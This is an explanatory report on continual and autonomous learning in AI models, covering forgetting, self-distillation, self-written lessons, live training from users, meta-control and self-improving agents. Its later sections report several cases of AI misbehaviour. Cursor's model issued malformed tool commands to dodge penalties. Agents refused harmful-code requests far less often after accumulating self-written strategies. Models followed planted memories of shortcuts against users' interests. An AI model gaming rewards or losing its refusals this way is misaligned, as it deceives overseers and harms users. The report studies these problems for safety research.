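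A second remedy is to protect the weights that matter for the old task. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, estimates each weight's importance and penalizes changes to the important ones. The American output depends on a but not on b, so the penalty keeps a near 0 and leaves b free to change, though the weights in a large network rarely divide so cleanly between tasks.

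Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small added module. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to a large table of weights. If the large table is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin ones are 32 wide, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the module restores the original model exactly, but while it is active, the module can change the model's answers to questions it could already answer.

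### Why a model's own answers do less damage

The remaining remedy is to train the model on its own outputs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain why this helps. Suppose a model knows one wrong repair for a bug and two right ones:

| Repair | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After copying someone who always uses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 60% | 0% | 0% |
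| B (right) | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| C (right) | 10% | 25% | 100% |

Both trained models are now always right. But reinforcement learning only reweighted what the model already did, so it still prefers B to C by three to one, whereas copying replaced its habits with someone else's. A measure called KL divergence shows how far each has moved:

```
KL = Σ new · ln( new / old )

reinforcement learning:  0.75·ln(0.75/0.30) + 0.25·ln(0.25/0.10)  ≈  0.92
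copying:                 1.00·ln(1.00/0.10)                        ≈  2.30
```

The researchers prove that dropping the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives the smallest KL of any behaviour that is always right.

They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. For each method they trained dozens of models with different settings, to compare forgetting at the same level of success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on old tasks nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. KL measured only on the new task predicted forgetting fairly well in the language models (R² = 0.71) and very well in a tiny network that recognised digits (0.96). The best predictor was the same formula with "new" and "old" swapped, but in the tiny network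 the unswapped version did almost as well. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

However, demonstrations aren't harmful in themselves. For the digit network, the researchers could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the model's original behaviour, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Each model learned only one new task, so the experiments don't show what happens over a long series of tasks. The researchers also don't know why a larger shift does more damage, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

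### Turning demonstrations into the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning needs a score, but many tasks come only with demonstrations. For these tasks, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use on-policy distillation, which needs no score but, like reinforcement learning, trains the student on its own answers. The teacher is the same model with a demonstration in its context. On the tool-use task, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one, so the model with a demonstration was good enough to teach the model without one.

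They first trained three copies of that model, each on a different skill. Before this training, the model averaged 65.5% on six older benchmarks.

| Skill | Before | After fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Old tasks, fine-tuning | Old tasks, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

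Some losses don't show in the averages. After training on science questions, the self-distilled model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, compared with a fall to 35.3 after ordinary fine-tuning.

The team then taught one model three skills in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept the earlier skills while learning the later ones, whereas with fine-tuning each skill faded once training moved on. Three skills are still few compared with what a person would learn in a year at a job. The method also depends on a capable model. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion weights, but about four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and still needed a demonstration for each question. Another model, GPT-4o, provided the demonstrations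 for the science questions.

### Models that write their own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. Software fine-tunes a LoRA module on the list, then tests the model on questions about the passage without showing the passage again. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kinds of list that most improve its answers.

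A Qwen model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage itself. Training on the model's own lists raised accuracy to 39.7%, and two rounds of reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% achieved with lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1. When the model learned 200 passages together, it scored 43.8%. But asking the model to rewrite the passage instead of writing a list gave 49.4% without reinforcement learning and 55.6% with it. The researchers' choice of instruction therefore mattered at least as much as what the model learned about writing its own training material.

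In a second test, a 1-billion-weight Llama model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. It succeeded in 72.5% of 40 attempts on eight puzzles, up from 20% before reinforcement learning. With settings designed by people, it solved all eight. The researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

Zweiger and colleagues also updated the model on eight passages in sequence. Its accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually but never collapsed. SEAL had no special protection against forgetting, and small modules alone were evidently not enough to prevent it. As *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out, SEAL's model chooses only the training text and settings, while people specify the procedure that updates the weights.

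Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, combine self-written lessons with added modules. In their design, some parts of the network change often and others rarely. Before new experience overwrites a fast-changing part, the model stops taking input and "sleeps":

1. Software adds a small module to a slower part and freezes the weights already there.
2. Training adjusts the module until the updated model reproduces what it did before the update.
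3. The software overwrites the fast part and clears out its old modules.
4. In a stage called dreaming, the model writes practice text and trains on it, much as in SEAL. (Anthropic's dreaming feature only tidies up text notes.)

The tested models had 1 to 8 billion weights. The clearest test of forgetting used two languages that were new to the model, Manchu and Kalamang. When a model learned one after the other in its context, it lost most of its gains. With three stages of consolidation, it translated nearly as well as when it learned each language separately.

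The gains over SEAL were smaller. On questions about one passage, the best version scored 48.9% and SEAL 46.7%, and with 200 passages the scores were 46.2% and 43.2%. Without dreaming, the single-passage score fell to 35.7%, so most of the improvement on facts came from dreaming, the stage that resembles SEAL. On the eight puzzles, the sleeping model scored 80% and SEAL 72.5%. If both made 40 attempts, they differed by three successes, which could easily be luck.

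Google Research's October 2026 announcement, *The sleep framework*, presents this method as a way for models to integrate new facts continuously. Results on two languages don't show that it would work over years. The slower parts also gain weights with each sleep, so a long-lived model would need room for more weights or a way to choose what to discard.

### Learning from live use

Cursor has gone furthest in public with training on real users. In September 2025 it described this for Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. A suggestion earned 0.75 if the user accepted it and −0.25 if not, and staying silent earned 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for a suggestion is:

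```
0.75·p − 0.25·(1 − p)  =  p − 0.25
```

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the estimated chance of acceptance is above 25%. With more than 400 million requests a day, Cursor needed about two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users thus accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main gain was fewer interruptions.

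In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, its model for whole coding tasks. The signals included whether the model's edits stayed in the code and whether the user sent a dissatisfied reply. Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. When it compared versions on live users, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. Although these improvements are small and Cursor measured them on its own product, they come from users' actual work.

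Live training also produced reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded attempts that contained a malformed tool command, so Composer learned to issue one when an attempt was likely to fail, avoiding the penalty. This stopped when Cursor began counting such commands as failures.

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines notes with weight changes for a single user's assistant. After failures, a language model writes general rules, such as backing up a file before a destructive command, and the harness adds the relevant ones to the context from then on. Separately, reinforcement learning updates a LoRA module when the user seems to be away, meaning during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a calendar meeting.

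The two processes could interfere with each other. For example, if the assistant deletes a file without a backup and this failure leads to the backup rule, training on the old attempt would penalise the model for a mistake that the rule already prevents. MetaClaw therefore discards attempts from before the latest rule change.

The researchers tested MetaClaw on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. Kimi K2.5's accuracy rose from 21.4% to 40.6%, close to the 41.1% that GPT-5.2 scored without MetaClaw. The rules alone improved accuracy by up to 32% in relative terms, which would raise 21.4% to about 28%, so the weight updates probably contributed a good deal. According to The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings*, Kimi's pass rate on tasks that required correct files rose from under 5% to about 16%, and every version did much worse after day 25,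 when the tasks got harder. Each question in the 30-day part came with the result of the previous one, feedback that real users don't reliably provide.

People still supplied a good deal in all of these systems:

| System | Model size | Series tested | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL's Razor | 3 billion (language), 7 billion (robot) | One new task | Tasks, automatic scores and training schedule |
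| Self-distillation | 3 to 14 billion | Three skills, with the 7-billion model | Questions, sources of demonstrations and order of skills |
| SEAL | 1 and 7 billion | Eight passages | Passages, test questions and update procedure |
| Sleep | 1 to 8 billion | Two languages | New material, tests and sleep schedule |
| MetaClaw | Kimi K2.5, about a trillion | 30 and 14 simulated days | Tasks, corrections, scoring method and idle-time rules |
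| Cursor | Not stated | Continuous live use | Users' tasks and reactions; the company's rewards and release tests |

Dupoux and colleagues' claim that models learn "essentially nothing" after release therefore needs qualifying. It's still true of any one version of Composer, whose weights don't change while a customer uses it. But the service as a whole learns from its users, and an experience can lead to a change in the weights within hours. What the service learns also differs from what the new employee learns. A reward pooled over many customers can teach a model to make edits that last, but is unlikely to teach it where one company keeps its region setting.

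### Are weight updates necessary?

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI systems must eventually store what they learn in their weights. He says that a context that keeps growing as a model learns from more users won't scale, and that people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. He also considers it wasteful that the computation used to serve users does so little to improve the model.

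He also sets out the opposing case, that longer contexts and an occasional new model might be enough. Employees often need six months to become productive, but perhaps six months of experience will fit into a context window. Training is expensive, but a company does it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

A rough calculation supports Patel's first premise. While a model works, it stores intermediate results for every token in its context. For the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, these take up about 0.33 megabytes per token. An assistant that read a million tokens each working day would read about 125 million in six months, and the stored results would take up about 41 terabytes. Newer models store less per token, but keeping everything in this form for every user still looks impractical. However, a harness can condense or search old work instead of keeping all of it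 in context, so the premise is a stronger argument against unlimited context than against notes and files.

The evidence on compression is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues' 2026 experiments included facts about natural disasters from after the model's training. They compared putting these facts into the weights with giving the model the right article for each question:

| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
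|---|---|---|
| Right article in the context | 91% | 100% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Training on the articles as plain text | 9% | 7% |

Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, required the model to use the facts and not just repeat them. Storing the facts in the weights gave no advantage over supplying them in the context on these questions, and the simplest way of storing them barely worked. However, the comparison favours the context, because real search software sometimes fetches the wrong article. The language experiment had the opposite result, since consolidation preserved what was lost with the context alone.

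The opposing case also has weak points. Patel quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models may do worse when they serve longer contexts than they trained on. Patel infers that practice on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, although he concedes that he may be reading too much into it. Behrouz and colleagues call periodic retraining effective but too expensive to repeat often. Infrequent retraining is less of a problem for a general skill, which can be added to the next model, than for one company's habits, which the next general model probably won't contain anyway.

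Another problem with weight updates, as Patel himself stresses, is that models need far more examples than people do. MetaClaw waits until it has collected enough attempts, because training on too few gives unstable results. Cursor has enormous traffic to learn from, but one developer may not give enough feedback in a week to teach the model much.

Context and files currently seem better than weight updates for storing facts about a repository, since people can inspect and correct them. The case for weight updates is stronger for skills that are hard to write down, such as judging which repairs a team will accept. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would give two assistants the same months of work and computing budget, with one updating its weights nightly and the other relying on notes and an occasional new model.

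### Practical obstacles

A model can memorise parts of its training data, so a model trained on one company's code might reproduce that code for another. Deleting a customer's data from the weights after training is also hard. Cursor can't train on code from users who choose its privacy mode. MetaClaw reads the user's calendar and trains in the cloud, which some employers wouldn't allow.

Giving each user separate weights would keep what a model learns from one customer from affecting another's model. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, so a million full copies would need 14 million gigabytes. Storing a LoRA module with 1% as many weights for each user would instead take 140,000 gigabytes, which a large company could afford. Training is the bigger expense. SEAL took 30 to 45 seconds on a pair of high-end chips to train on and test a single lesson. At 40 seconds each,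 one lesson per day for a million users would occupy about 460 such pairs around the clock, and leading models are much larger.

Users can also corrupt the feedback, deliberately or not. Suppose a model trained with Tab's rewards suggests an insecure way to use a library, and honest programmers accept the suggestion 15% of the time. Its average reward is the acceptance rate minus 0.25, or −0.10, so training discourages it. If fake accounts that always accept it supply 12% of the feedback, the acceptance rate rises to just over 25% and training starts to encourage it. Reaching 12% would be hard for a popular library but might take only a few accounts for an obscure one. Honest users can have the same effect by accepting code that looks right but isn't, as a British developer might accept a repair that breaks American dates.

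Finally, a model that keeps changing is hard to test. If a new version appears every five hours, an outside evaluation that takes two weeks will finish about 67 versions late. Cursor runs its own tests before each release, but such tests can miss gradual losses. On 500 tasks, a score of 70% has a standard error of about two points, so a drop of 0.2 points between versions would go unnoticed. After 50 such drops, the model would be ten points worse. Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with the previous one, would reveal the decline if the tests cover the affected ability. Behavior learned in safety training could also decline this way.

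## Deciding what to learn and when

Before an AI system stores a lesson in a file or in its weights, someone or something has to decide that the lesson is worth learning. Meta-control is the process of deciding what to learn from, which method to use, and when to learn. People make most of these decisions for current AI systems.

### What engineers decide

Suppose British users keep rejecting a coding model's fixes to date-handling code. An engineer has to spot the pattern among thousands of complaints and decide whether it's worth fixing. She can collect demonstrations, build tasks with tests, or add a line to the harness's instructions. If she chooses reinforcement learning, she also sets the reward, mixes in older tasks so the model doesn't forget them, and watches the scores for signs of cheating. Then she decides whether to release the new version.

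Developers' reports describe many decisions about what a model should learn and when. DeepSeek used human-preference rewards only near the end of training, and Cursor rewrote a reward after its model learned to dodge penalties. Dupoux and colleagues describe the standard training order for a language model as a rigid recipe: a huge phase of text prediction, then a separate phase of reinforcement learning. Developers now mix the stages more than that, but they still plan the training themselves. A new employee, by contrast, can switch between reading the code, running it and asking a colleague several times in an hour.

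### What infants and monkeys choose

In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) studied which events hold infants' attention by recording when the infants looked away. In their first experiment, 42 infants aged seven or eight months watched animations of a box opening and closing. The box sometimes had a toy inside, with a different probability in each animation. The animation stopped when the infant looked away for more than a second.

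The researchers calculated how surprising each event would be to an ideal observer who had counted everything so far:

```
P(event)  = (times it has happened + 1) / (openings so far + 2)
surprise  = −log₂ P(event)
```

If the toy was there the first four times, the observer gives it a probability of 5/6 the next time. Seeing it again carries 0.26 bits of surprise, and finding the box empty carries 2.58. The infants were least likely to look away at around 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 42%. They were more likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising.

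The effect was small. An event two standard deviations from the average surprise raised the chance of looking away by about 23%, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The analysis didn't account for differences between infants, so it may overstate the certainty of the result. A second experiment, with three boxes and 30 infants, found a much stronger effect in the same direction.

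Looking at something doesn't necessarily mean wanting more of it. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen with two buttons, each of which made a puppet pop up from behind a hedge. One button made the puppet appear in nearly the same place every time, while the other varied its position more, around a centre that shifted every five presses. The monkeys got no food or other reward.

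Monkeys can prefer a button for its colour or side, so the researchers also ran sessions in which the buttons only played a sound. The estimated chance of choosing the more variable button was 47.5% in those sessions and 57.1% when the puppet appeared. In a second experiment, the other button put the puppet in completely random places. The estimated chance of choosing the moderately variable button rose from 46.4% to 59.9%. Only eight monkeys played enough to be included in the first analysis, and five in the second. The first experiment's puppet sessions alone were compatible with no preference, so the evidence is the change between conditions.

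Extreme surprise doesn't always make infants lose interest. *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events* summarises an experiment by Stahl and Feigenson in which 11-month-olds saw objects do impossible things, such as vanish behind one screen and reappear behind another. The infants explored these objects more than ordinary ones and were more likely to learn something new about them. Perhaps infants find a single broken rule worth investigating, but not a long run of unpredictable events.

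### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux and colleagues want to build this kind of choice into AI. Their design has two learning systems and a third that directs them. System A learns from observation, by predicting missing parts of what it sees or reads. It can absorb enormous amounts of data but can't choose which data to get next. System B learns from action, by trying things and following a reward, but it needs a great many attempts when many actions are possible.

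Each system could make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can help System B in three ways:

- It condenses what the senses deliver, and the range of possible actions, into something simpler to search.
- It supplies a world model, so that System B can compare actions before trying one.
- It provides a reward for exploring, based on where its own predictions are poor or uncertain.

System B helps System A by collecting better data. It can point a camera at whatever System A predicts badly, or change one thing to see whether it affects another. Even when System B is pursuing another goal, it produces recordings that System A can learn from.

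Copying another person requires learning both from a demonstration and on one's own. A child learning to tie a shoelace has to work out which of its own movements would have the effect it saw, and then practise them. Robot developers often have a person steer the robot so that it doesn't have to translate movements from another body to its own, but this limits how many skills they can add.

System M, for meta-control, would control when the AI watches and when it practises. It would use a few simple signals to open or close connections between System A, System B and a memory of past episodes, much as part of a computer network sets the routes for data without handling the data itself. Some signals describe the learning, such as prediction error, confidence or novelty. Others come from the body, such as pain or a low battery, or from built-in detectors for things like faces and a direct gaze.

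The three kinds of decision below show what System M would take over from engineers.

| Decision | Engineers now | Animals | System M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data to use | Filter web pages and discard useless tasks | Infants attend to faces and to moderately surprising events | Opens and closes streams of data |
| What to aim for | Write rewards and set how fast the weights change | Some abilities develop most easily at a certain age | Gives Systems A and B targets and internal rewards |
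| Which mode to be in | Schedule the training stages | The brain replays the day's events during sleep | Switches each system between learning and acting |

In the date bug example, the assistant might swap the day and month and expect all the tests to pass, but then see the American test fail. Because the prediction error is large, System M would stop further edits and have System A study how the program handles customers. After the repair, System M would save the episode and later replay it to both systems as training data.

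Researchers have built parts of this separately. In active learning, a model picks the examples it is least certain about and people label only those, which can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In other systems, a controller chooses between planning slowly and responding quickly to a problem. According to Dupoux and colleagues, the field still lacks a single controller that does all of these jobs.

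They also assume that System M never changes during a lifetime. They acknowledge that this may look extreme, since people acquire ways of learning from their culture, for instance at school. They answer that a fixed controller could still notice that someone is teaching and send the lesson to Systems A and B. This accounts better for a child taking in a lesson than for a student learning to study differently. A programmer who wastes several afternoons might learn to ask for help sooner, and it isn't obvious where a fixed System M would store that change.

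### Evolution outside, a lifetime inside

The three systems depend on each other from the start. System A needs the data that System B collects, System B needs System A's simplified view of the world, and System M needs meaningful signals from both. Animals avoid the problem because evolution gives them a partly organised brain at birth. Dupoux and colleagues therefore propose two nested loops:

```
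outer loop (evolution):   find the "genes" φ that minimise  L( A₀ … A_K, B₀ … B_K )

inner loop (a lifetime):  A₀, B₀, M     =  Init(φ)
                          A_i+1, B_i+1  =  Update(M, A_i, B_i, environment)
```

The genes φ set the starting state of Systems A, B and M. Over a lifetime of K updates, A and B change while M stays the same. The penalty L measures how badly that lifetime went, and the outer loop adjusts the genes for the next generation. People specify only L and the environments, which would begin simple and become more varied so that the three systems could develop together.

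A whole lifetime gives the outer loop just one result to learn from. The researchers expect to need millions of simulated lifetimes, each with millions of data points. Even one million of each makes:

```
1,000,000 lifetimes × 1,000,000 data points = 1,000,000,000,000
```

A trillion data points is fewer than the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training data, so the number alone doesn't rule the idea out. But at one data point per second, a lifetime of a million data points would last only 12 days, while a four-year-old has been awake for about 58 million seconds. Producing each data point would also take far more computation than producing a token of text, because it requires simulating a world with objects and other agents. And because later generations depend on earlier ones, a bigger computer can't run them all at once.

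Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint and haven't built or tested any of it. They think fully autonomous learning is probably decades away, but this is a judgement rather than a calculated estimate. Even if the design worked, people would still choose what counts as a successful life.

### Curiosity and random noise

The simplest way to make a system curious is to reward it for surprise, on the theory that a bad prediction shows it has something left to learn. But some things stay surprising forever. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* gives the example of a child who, by attending only to the most surprising events, might get stuck watching the pattern of raindrops.

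The programmer's version of raindrops is a flaky test, one that passes or fails at random, perhaps because it depends on the speed of the network. Suppose an assistant tries to predict the results of three kinds of test. Its average surprise, in bits per run, might develop like this:

| Test | Runs 1–100 | Runs 101–200 | Runs 201–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaky, passes half the time | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
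| Of an unfamiliar date function | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Of a function it knows well | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An assistant rewarded for surprise would rerun the flaky test indefinitely. The usual remedy is to reward learning progress, the drop in error from one period to the next:

```
learning progress = earlier error − later error
```

The assistant now gets no reward for working on the flaky test or the familiar function. For the date function, it gets a reward of 0.4 and then 0.3, and the reward keeps shrinking as the assistant masters the function.

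A preference for moderate surprise wouldn't solve the problem, because a fair coin carries one bit of surprise per toss, close to the 1.25 bits that best held the infants' attention. Engineers who select tasks by difficulty face the same problem. If a flaky test decides whether a code repair passes, about half of all attempts succeed, so the task looks ideal for training even though the score has nothing to do with the repair.

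People seem to follow something like learning progress. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among learning activities and found evidence that progress helps guide the choice. They describe it as a rule of thumb that takes little mental effort and keeps people from spending time on things they can't learn. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) had 102 children guess where characters were hiding and let them switch characters freely. The children preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more progress. Those with a greater interest in progress also tended to learn better, although the correlation can't show which caused the other.

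A system that follows learning progress too closely will give up on a hard subject that shows no progress in the first week but a lot in the third. The children's liking for novelty might help, since it provides a reason to start before there is any progress to measure.

### Agents that improve agents

One alternative to building a System M is to have AI agents do the engineers' work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Darwin Gödel Machine* with a coding agent that rewrites its own harness. The name refers to a theoretical machine that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers tested each change instead.

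They began with a simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The process then repeats:

1. Software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours high scores but also agents with few offspring, and every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
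4. The copy takes a coding benchmark. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and, in a separate run, from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several languages. The new features included better editing tools and a way for the agent to review its own work. The process did better than two variants, one in which the original agent made all the changes and one that always built on the latest version. An agent that performs poorly can contain an idea that proves useful several generations later, and the archive preserves it.

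The gain is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because picking the best of many agents by their benchmark scores also rewards luck. The researchers do report that the features helped with other models and benchmarks. But the model's weights never changed, and people chose the benchmark and fixed the rules for selecting parents. The agent influenced its own learning only in the second step, where it decided which weakness to work on. A successor called Hyperagents also lets the system edit the procedure that makes the changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

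Improving a harness is only part of an AI engineer's job. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents small machine learning projects, such as forecasting traffic or finding an equation that fits some data. For each project, an agent had 30 minutes to choose methods, run experiments and pick a final solution. The projects were grouped into series of three to five related tasks. In one condition, the agent kept its session and files throughout a series, and in the other it started each project from scratch.

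The researchers measured the final solution and also how early good solutions arrived, by averaging the best score so far over the whole 30 minutes. Suppose two agents both end up with a score of 0.8, one after 5 minutes and the other after 15:

```
early agent:  0.8 × 25/30  ≈  0.67
late agent:   0.8 × 15/30  =  0.40
```

The early agent is 27 points ahead on this measure, although the final solutions are equally good. The real results resemble this example. The table gives the average benefit of keeping experience, in points out of 100.

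| Agent | Good solutions early | Final solution |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience gave every agent a faster start, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions. After Qin and colleagues subtracted the advantage of an earlier and better first solution, no agent searched better with experience than without it. The agents had learned what to try first, but apparently not how to decide what to try next. In one case, a very specific note from an earlier project kept Sonnet using a weaker type of model. The series were short, though, and most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

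AI companies say that agents already do a good deal of this work on real models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites a test in which a model reruns published research using the original code and data. Success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later, but rerunning a study involves few decisions about what to study. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

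Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, and humans supervised the work. If the same method produced both figures, the low February figure suggests that the raters weren't crediting Claude with everything. But they could overlook the same things Claude does about what leading a project involves. The figure is also a share of work, so the few decisions that matter most for meta-control, such as what the next model should be good at, could all fall in the other 74%.

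### When one model retrains another

Suppose Claude notices that a new model keeps getting British dates wrong. Claude builds practice tasks, trains the model on them and checks the result, all without an engineer. By this report's definition, the new model still hasn't learned autonomously, because another system supplied the tasks and feedback and decided when to train it.

The answer changes if the learner is the pair of models, or a series in which each version trains the next. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, give four conditions for saying that an agent has improved, and not just the code it wrote. The change must affect a lasting part of the agent, come from its own coding experience, get used in later work and improve that work. A series of models that learned from its own failures could meet all four. The conditions don't cover who set the goal, though,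 so a series could meet them while people still chose every skill it practised.

People can be autonomous even when others influence them. *Towards Teachable Autonomous Agents* (Sigaud, Caselles-Dupré et al., 2021) discusses a 1976 study in which a tutor helped 30 children aged three to five build a wooden pyramid. Much of the tutor's work was getting each child to take up the goal, persist and not become discouraged, so the tutor shared the child's meta-control. None of the children copied the tutor blindly. A retrained model would be in a similar position if it could request practice on tasks that were hard for it, or flag examples that looked wrong. The paper doesn't recommend complete independence, because an agent that ignored people's needs would probably be useless to them.

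### Safety drift

The freer a system is to explore, the harder it is to guarantee that it pursues its intended goals. Dupoux and colleagues call this a tension between adaptability and controllability, and suggest that people may need ways to audit and restrict System M. They also warn that a system with internal rewards for curiosity or learning progress could go wrong in the way animals sometimes do. Evolution gave animals drives such as play because these usually helped them survive, but the same drives can lead to addiction.

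Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for such problems in existing systems. They found that every model they tested became less safe after training with Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself programming puzzles. When they repeated the training on two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually. A model trained to operate a computer stopped avoiding suspicious websites, although its training was not meant to teach this.

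Weights don't have to change for this to happen. The team had a coding agent built on a 480-billion-weight Qwen model work through SWE-bench Verified three times and write down useful strategies. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context:

| | Without strategies | With strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |

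The strategies came from ordinary bug fixing. Perhaps advice about completing tasks made the model more inclined to complete tasks it would otherwise have refused, but the two figures don't establish that choosing its own lessons was the cause. Testing that would require also giving the same model coding tips written by people. If its refusals fell as much with those tips, the problem would be with coding advice in general.

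In another experiment, researchers wrote 40 sets of memories suggesting that some shortcut had pleased people in the past. For example, a customer-service agent whose refunds had earned good ratings might offer refunds that nobody asked for. Leading models from 2025 followed such shortcuts against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. The result shows that misleading experience can steer a strong model, but it doesn't measure how often real experience is misleading, because the researchers wrote the memories themselves.

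Later work has mostly raised further concerns without measuring them. Qin and colleagues point out that a wrong assumption or malicious file from one project could affect every later project, but they didn't test this. According to Zhou and colleagues, commercial products mostly limit such changes to notes and harnesses, which people can inspect.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records which agent each version came from, which makes changes easier to trace. Zhang and colleagues also ran their experiments in isolated environments under human oversight. But an agent only has to work and be able to edit code to join the archive. A version that had stopped refusing harmful requests could join, and if it scored well, it would probably be used to produce new versions. Requiring agents to pass a refusal test would catch this problem, but not changes in behaviour that nobody had thought to test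 for.

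## What coding assistants show, and whether it carries over to other work

Coding assistants have gained more from trial and error than AI systems in most other practical work. This may be because the training methods are powerful enough to work almost anywhere, or because programming is unusually easy to practise. If ease of practice is the main reason, better scores at fixing bugs are a poor guide to how soon AI will be good at running a business or winning a court case.

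### Why coding advanced early

Programmers have published an enormous record of their work. A public repository contains the finished code and often the bug reports, the discussions, the earlier versions and the change that fixed each problem. Models imitate this material in pretraining, and AI developers then turn it into practice tasks. Few lawyers or managers leave a comparable public record of what they tried before they got something right.

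Many programs also come with tests, so software can score an attempt without waiting for a person. A failed attempt usually provides information beyond the score. Zhou and colleagues point out that compiler messages and stack traces (lists of the function calls that led to an error) narrow down what went wrong. If the date function crashes on an empty field, the trace shows which line failed. By contrast, a company that loses a customer may never find out why.

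A repository is easy to copy, so a model can start each attempt at a bug from the same code, and any difference in scores comes from what the model did or from chance. Developers can often rerun an old attempt if they recorded which versions of the tools it used.

Finally, most mistakes in a copied repository are easy to undo. An assistant can delete the region check, see which tests fail and put it back. This helps in training, where the model has to try things that don't work, and in ordinary use, where the assistant can test a guess before anyone relies on it. Mistakes are no longer easy to undo when the assistant sends an email or changes a live database.

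### How Claude rewrote Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. He works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own products.

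The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and many of Bun's leaks and crashes came from code that did this twice or not at all. Rust's compiler catches many such mistakes before the program runs. The port went like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide and later added a table of how long each piece of data has to stay in memory.
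2. They tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated the remaining files in the same way. None of the new code worked yet.
4. The copies worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, got the basic commands to run, and then fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six platforms.

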